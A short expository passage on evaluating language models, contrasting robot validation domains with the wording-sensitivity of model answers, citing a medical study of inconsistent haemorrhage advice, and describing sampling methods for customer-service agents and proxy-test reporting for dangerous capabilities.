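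The validation domain is harder to define for a language model than for a gripper. An engineer can tell whether a 1.5 kg parcel lies between the tested weights of 1 and 2 kg, but nobody has a comparable scale for requests in ordinary language. Two messages that differ by one word can get opposite answers. In the British medical study, two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

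For customer service, a company can still follow most of the warehouse procedure. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area. If the company draws those tasks at random within each group and weights the groups by how often they occur, it can combine the two sets of results as the warehouse company did. No such sample exists for a dangerous capability, so a certificate should report the model's score on the proxy test without stating a rate of real-world harm.
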